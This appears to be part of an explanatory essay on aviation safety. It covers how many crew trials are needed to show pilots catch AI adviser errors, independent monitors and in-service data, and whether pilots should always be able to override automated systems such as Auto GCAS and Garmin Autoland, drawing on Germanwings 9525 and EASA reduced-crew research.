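The adviser in the first illustration would need the number of crews in the bottom row. With two pilots in each crew, that means nearly 6,000 pilots for one kind of error. Airlines could perhaps reach that number by adding an unannounced AI error to the simulator sessions that crews already attend, but pilots would soon warn their colleagues to expect it.

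The FAA's evaluations of pilot training for new aircraft usually use two or three airline crews, in addition to FAA pilots, according to Cardosi and colleagues. Such a test can reveal a confusing display, but it gives very little information about how often crews miss errors. Even if all three crews caught an error, the true miss rate could be as high as 63%.

#### Which crews, and what counts as a pass

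The calculation assumes that the crews in the trial resemble those who will fly the aircraft. The 2020 law requires manufacturers to include airline pilots with different levels of experience in their operational evaluations. It also refers to pilots from foreign airlines. Cardosi and colleagues would rather leave these pilots out, arguing that differences in training, culture and language make the results harder to interpret. They cite research in which pilots who spoke English as a second language took longer to respond to malfunctions because of the handbook's technical wording.

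That objection is reasonable when comparing two aircraft, but not when making a safety case. If the manufacturer will sell the aircraft to those airlines, their pilots' slower responses are part of the risk, and leaving them out would make the aircraft look safer than it is.

The manufacturer should also decide before the trial what counts as catching the error. A pilot might voice a doubt but follow the advice anyway, or reject it too late. In past FAA evaluations, experts decided case by case whether to give a crew another try or to discount a pilot's result as unusual, and did not document their reasons. In a trial of 29 crews, discarding one miss as unusual would turn a failure into a pass. Even if no results are discarded, simulator performance is a best case, as Cardosi and colleagues point out, because simulators lack many things that affect pilots on real flights.

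### Asking less of the pilot

An independent monitor could make the claim much easier to prove. This separate system would check the adviser's output using different data and block advice that breaks a safety limit, such as advice to land on a runway that is too short. Suppose it stops 99% of the hazardous advice in the first illustration. The pilot would then see hazardous advice once in a million hours and could miss one case in ten without exceeding the limit. The manufacturer would need 29 successful crews instead of 2,995.

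Engineers can test the monitor on many thousands of recorded or simulated cases, because its response doesn't depend on surprise. They still need to test crews on the errors it misses. These may be harder than average for pilots to notice, particularly if the monitor has already removed the obvious ones. The monitor must also actually be independent of the adviser. If both use the same weather report, the monitor will approve mistakes caused by errors in that report.

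### Recording what happens in service

Trials before approval cannot cover every airline, route and kind of error, so the manufacturer also needs evidence from ordinary flights. In objective EXP-09, EASA asks manufacturers to record data for investigators. The same data could show how often the adviser was wrong, how often pilots rejected its advice, and whether they were right to.

These records can test some parts of the safety case much sooner than others. About 30,000 flight hours without any hazardous advice would support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the adviser gives such advice no more than once in 10,000 hours. A large airline could collect that many hours in weeks. During this period, the adviser could run with its recommendations hidden from the crew, so that its errors put nobody at risk.

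Showing that hazardous outcomes happen no more than once in 10 million hours would take about 30 million hours without one. Running the adviser with its output hidden from pilots cannot provide this evidence, because pilots cannot catch or miss errors in advice they never see. Once the adviser is in use, the most informative records will be of wrong advice that a crew followed without a hazardous outcome. Someone has to look for these cases, since a crew who never noticed the error will not report it.

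## Should the pilot always be able to override?

Pilots should be able to override AI in most situations. If a pilot is unconscious or reacts too late, a system has to act without waiting for permission, but it can still let an alert pilot cancel its actions. The case for removing the override is that a pilot who is awake may do the wrong thing, through confusion or malice, but removing it also creates dangers.

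### The case for limits

A pilot can lose consciousness without warning. *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American accident data for 1980 to 1989. On charter and other on-demand flights, 32 cases of pilot incapacitation led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and each time the other pilot recovered the aircraft. The records may exaggerate this difference by missing lone pilots who fainted briefly and recovered.

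Conscious pilots can also fly into the ground. Two F-16 pilots died this way within a month in late 2014, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. One became disoriented during an interception, and the other lost his bearings on a landing approach. Other pilots recognize the danger too late to respond, and very rarely, a pilot crashes on purpose.

These cases call for different remedies:

| The pilot is | What would help | Must the system also refuse an override? |
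|---|---|---|
| Unconscious | A system that starts by itself | Only if the pilot's body is pressing on the controls |
| Too slow | A system that starts by itself | No |
| Disoriented | A system that starts by itself | Only if the pilot fights it |
| Malicious | A system the pilot cannot cancel | Yes |

### Fighters that pull up by themselves

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is installed on many F-16s and has been on the F-35 since 2019. It uses GPS and a digital terrain map to compare the aircraft's projected path with the ground ahead. If a collision is imminent, it starts a recovery "at the last instant", in the words of AFRL, the US Air Force laboratory that developed it with Lockheed Martin.

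The system is deliberately designed to trigger late, activating only when a ground collision would otherwise happen, according to Air Combat Command. Fighter pilots often fly low or dive towards the ground on purpose, and an earlier recovery would interrupt them. Waiting also makes pilots less likely to disagree with the recovery, because by then an alert pilot would rarely have a better plan. A pilot who does disagree can use the system's override function, as Defence Blog reported.

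Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014, which is probably an earlier count. AFRL also estimates that 75% of F-16 deaths come from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of those accidents. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of F-16 deaths.

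Both counts come from organisations that built the system, and counting a save means judging that the pilot would not have recovered. That judgement is easy in some cases. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who lost consciousness under high g-forces before the system pulled his F-16 away from the ground.

Auto GCAS's record is strong evidence for letting a system act without permission, but not for locking the pilot out, because the pilot can still override it. Airlines could not simply copy the system, because airliners approach the ground on every flight and a violent pull-up could injure passengers who are not wearing seat belts.

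### Garmin Autoland's first emergency

Autoland can start by itself, or a passenger can start it by pressing a button. Godlewski (2026) reports in *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX* that the E1000 AX has activation points in several parts of the cabin. Autoland communicates with controllers while flying to the airport it has chosen. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, found only one recorded activation in a real emergency.

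On 20 December 2025, a twin-engine King Air B200 flying from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure. The operator's chief executive said Autoland started by itself after the cabin air became too thin, according to FLYING Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*. The pilots decided to leave it on, and it landed them safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

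The title of AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* is slightly misleading, since the operator says the crew decided only to let the system continue. The FAA confirmed that the pilot had lost communication with controllers and that the system had activated, but did not identify what triggered it, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025). Garmin confirmed the activation and the landing in a statement quoted in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands after Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025).

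The system sent automated messages that the pilots were incapacitated, but they were not. Thin cabin air is a good reason to suspect that a crew is unconscious, but not proof. The mistake did little harm because the crew were content to land where the system was taking them. If they had wanted another airport, they would have needed the override.

The crew could have overridden Autoland. The operator's statement, published by King Air Magazine, says the pilots were prepared to resume manual control if the system malfunctioned. It also cites section 91.3, the American rule on the pilot's final authority, as the basis for leaving Autoland engaged. The crew therefore used their authority when they chose not to override the system.

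A single success is weak evidence of reliability because it is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5% (at 95% confidence). The case for Autoland therefore still depends mainly on its certification tests.

### Germanwings flight 9525

On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings Airbus A320 was cruising at 38,000 feet on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. Twenty-nine seconds after the captain left the cockpit, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet, according to BEA's *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016). He had practised the setting on the previous flight.

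BEA found that the Germanwings co-pilot kept the cockpit door locked and did not respond to controllers, calls from the cabin or knocks on the door. The descent into the French Alps took about ten minutes, with the autopilot and autothrust engaged throughout. All 150 people on board died, according to AIN's *Germanwings Copilot Rehearsed Crash Settings* (2015).

Limiting the pilot's override would not have been enough to prevent this, because the autopilot carried out the co-pilot's instruction and he did not override anything. Envelope protection does not stop an aircraft from flying under control into a mountain. A system like Auto GCAS could have pulled the aircraft up, but a conscious pilot could have cancelled the manoeuvre. Only a terrain-avoidance system with no override would have helped, and it would have had to keep working until someone else gained control.

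The accident is also an argument against lockouts, because a designer who adds one to stop a particular threat cannot be sure whom else it will keep out. The captain had final authority as pilot in command, knew something was wrong and had several minutes to act, but could not get through the door, which security rules required to be strong enough to stop intruders.

### Testing the case for an unlimited override

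The first argument against limiting the pilot's override is that automation can act on false data. On Qantas flight 72 and the two 737 MAX aircraft, software acted on bad sensor readings. Automatic ground avoidance has a similar weakness, because it depends on an accurate aircraft position. Rutten and colleagues point to recent jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation, in which a transmitter blocks the signal or imitates it. A false position could make an aircraft pull up over flat ground or fail to avoid a hill. This is a good reason to let the pilot cancel the recovery, although an unconscious pilot could not do so.

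Designers also cannot foresee every emergency. The A320 crew who lost both engines over New York in 2009 landed on the Hudson River. Software designed to keep aircraft away from any surface except a runway might have hindered them. The Denver crew faced a milder version of this problem, because the software treated them as incapacitated when they were conscious.

Another objection is that it is unfair to hold pilots responsible for something they cannot control. That is true, but it is mainly an argument about liability, and lawmakers could make the operator or manufacturer liable for whatever happens during a lockout. Fairness to the pilot would not justify an override that made passengers less safe, but it does mean the law should change before regulators approve a lockout, since section 91.3 makes no exception for one.

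The strongest objection is that a lockout can start when it should not. In this invented example, pilots flying alone become incapacitated once in a million hours. A detector catches every case but also raises a false alarm once in 100,000 hours, and the automatic landing that follows fails one time in 20. Over 20 million hours, there would be 20 real cases and 200 false alarms:

| Design | Aircraft lost after real incapacitation | Aircraft lost after false alarms | Total |
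|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Automatic landing, no override | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Automatic landing, pilot can cancel | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Even the lockout is better than no system, but nearly all the remaining losses come from shutting out healthy pilots. The bottom row assumes that healthy pilots always cancel a false alarm and then land safely, but some will not cancel it, just as the Denver crew did not.

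It also assumes that incapacitated pilots never cancel. A pilot who is exhausted or short of oxygen may be able to press a button without being fit to decide whether to. Such cases seem to be much more common than sudden collapse. In a survey for the EASA project, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, though this probably includes severe fatigue. If many impaired pilots would cancel a system that was saving them, the argument for some restriction on overrides is much stronger. None of the systems described here has produced enough cases to settle the question.

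### Flights with fewer pilots

Manufacturers want EASA to allow one pilot to fly an airliner alone during cruise while the other rests, an arrangement called extended minimum-crew operations. Airbus and Dassault applied between 2019 and 2022, according to Travel Tomorrow. This arrangement could reduce the number of pilots needed on long flights, which now often carry extra crew so that everyone can rest. Single-pilot operations would go further, with one pilot on board from take-off to landing.

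EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to examine whether either arrangement could be as safe as flying with two pilots. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, drew on a literature review, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots, and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. They found several problems with leaving one pilot alone for about two and a half hours:

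- In an earlier simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation. No available equipment could detect as wide a range of signs.
- A pilot who has just woken up may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes. Pilots found it unrealistic to stay out of an emergency for a fixed recovery period, especially if the resting pilot was the captain.
- One pilot flying alone chose the wrong diversion airport during a medical emergency. The crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned.
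- Eighty per cent of crews in one experiment reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.
- The pilot flying could not leave the seat to use the toilet.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". This does not prove that equivalent safety is impossible, since manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they intend to use, and at least one experiment had few participants.

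The study also shows how having fewer pilots would create pressure for a lockout. If the only pilot in the cockpit collapses, the aircraft must stay stable and ignore the incapacitated pilot's control inputs until the other pilot arrives. This requires a way to determine that the pilot is incapacitated. The study calls for this protection but finds that detection equipment is not yet good enough, particularly for the subtle cases in which a pilot is most likely to interfere.

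For single-pilot flights, the companion report by Rutten and colleagues concludes that the aircraft would have to be able to fly and land by itself. The pilot would mostly monitor it and make decisions when something unforeseen happened. The experiments on monitoring suggest that people do this job badly, and nobody else would be on the flight deck to cross-check the pilot's decisions.

EASA responded by focusing on what it calls a Smart Cockpit, with systems that reduce workload and monitor the crew's alertness. These systems must first prove beneficial on flights with two pilots. EASA does not expect to decide on reduced crews until the end of the decade, according to FlightGlobal's *EASA expects longer timeline to decision on reduced-crew operations in cockpit*. EASA has called single-pilot airline flights "not foreseeable in the next decade", as afm.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out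 Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* reported.

In September 2026, the FAA ended a 40-year-old exemption that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation jets, a change affecting about 1,250 aircraft, according to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026). The FAA acted because of fatal accidents and widespread breaches of the exemption's conditions, according to *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026).

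Pilots' unions oppose both arrangements. IFALPA told ICAO that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot, and listed workload, incapacitation, fatigue and security among the risks. The president of ALPA, the American pilots' union, said in ITF's statement *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* (6 December 2026) that two pilots check each other's work, share the load when things go wrong and can take over from each other. The unions have jobs at stake, but the EASA study supports them on all three points. ALPA's *RCO Update* (2025) warned that the pressure for reduced crews had not ended with EASA's change of plan.

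### If a ground station could take control

Under one proposal for single-pilot flights, a ground operator would supervise several aircraft and give one of them full attention when needed. Giving every flight its own ground operator would save little, because the airline would still be paying for two people. Rutten and colleagues identify the security and reliability of the radio link as a critical problem. They also question how well an operator would handle a sudden emergency after hours of boredom.

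Their report does not settle who would have final authority. Under today's rules, a ground operator who is neither the pilot in command nor flying on that pilot's behalf could advise but would have no clear legal right to overrule the pilot on board. New rules would have to state when command passes to the ground, who declares the pilot unfit, and how a pilot who recovers gets command back.

They would also have to decide which threat matters more. If the ground can overrule the cockpit, it could stop a pilot like the one on Germanwings 9525, but anyone who broke into the link could take control of an aircraft with a healthy pilot, and perhaps of several aircraft at once. If the cockpit can always overrule the ground, an attacker gains much less, but the ground can't stop a malicious pilot. If the link fails while the pilot is incapacitated, the aircraft has to land itself.

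A compromise would let the ground operator take control only for safety or security reasons, much as EASA's level 3A limits a supervisor's power to override an AI system. This would define when an intervention was lawful, but it would not stop an attacker from sending the same command.

### Delay, confirmation and two-person control

Designers could restrict an override without removing it. Each method works against some failures and not others:

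| Restriction | Helps against | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Override takes effect after a delay | Accidental presses; hasty decisions | The system is wrong and seconds matter |
| Pilot has to confirm the override | Accidental presses; some confused pilots | The pilot is malicious, or too busy to answer |
| Two people have to agree | One malicious or impaired pilot | The other person is absent, asleep or unable to respond |

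A delay before an override takes effect suits decisions that take minutes. If a pilot cancels an automatic diversion, the system could continue the diversion for ten seconds while it warns everyone in the cockpit. That delay would be unacceptable in a mistaken dive like those on Qantas flight 72.

Asking the pilot to confirm an override could also be a simple test of whether the pilot is fit to fly. An incapacitated pilot slumped over the controls may press a button, but is unlikely to press it again when a message asks for a reply. Rutten and colleagues discuss a related device from railways, the dead man's switch, which requires a driver to keep responding. They warn that it would need careful design to avoid false alarms and interference with the pilot's other work. A pilot dealing with a fire might ignore the confirmation message and lose a justified override.

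Requiring two people to agree is the only one of these restrictions that could stop a determined pilot. It is hard to combine with reduced crews, because the second pilot would be asleep or not on board. It would also weaken an ordinary two-pilot crew, since one pilot must be able to act alone if the other collapses. An exception for this case would let a malicious pilot claim that the other was unfit.

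The requirement for two people to agree could instead apply to locking a pilot out. Either pilot could normally override alone, but a crew member outside the cockpit and an operator on the ground could together order the aircraft to stop descending and hold a safe altitude. On Germanwings 9525, the captain was at the cockpit door and controllers were calling the aircraft, so two people might have agreed within the ten minutes available. An attacker would need to break into the link to the aircraft and get the crew member's consent or code. Hijackers could still force a crew member to cooperate, and the ground operator would have to judge remotely whether the threat was inside or outside the cockpit.
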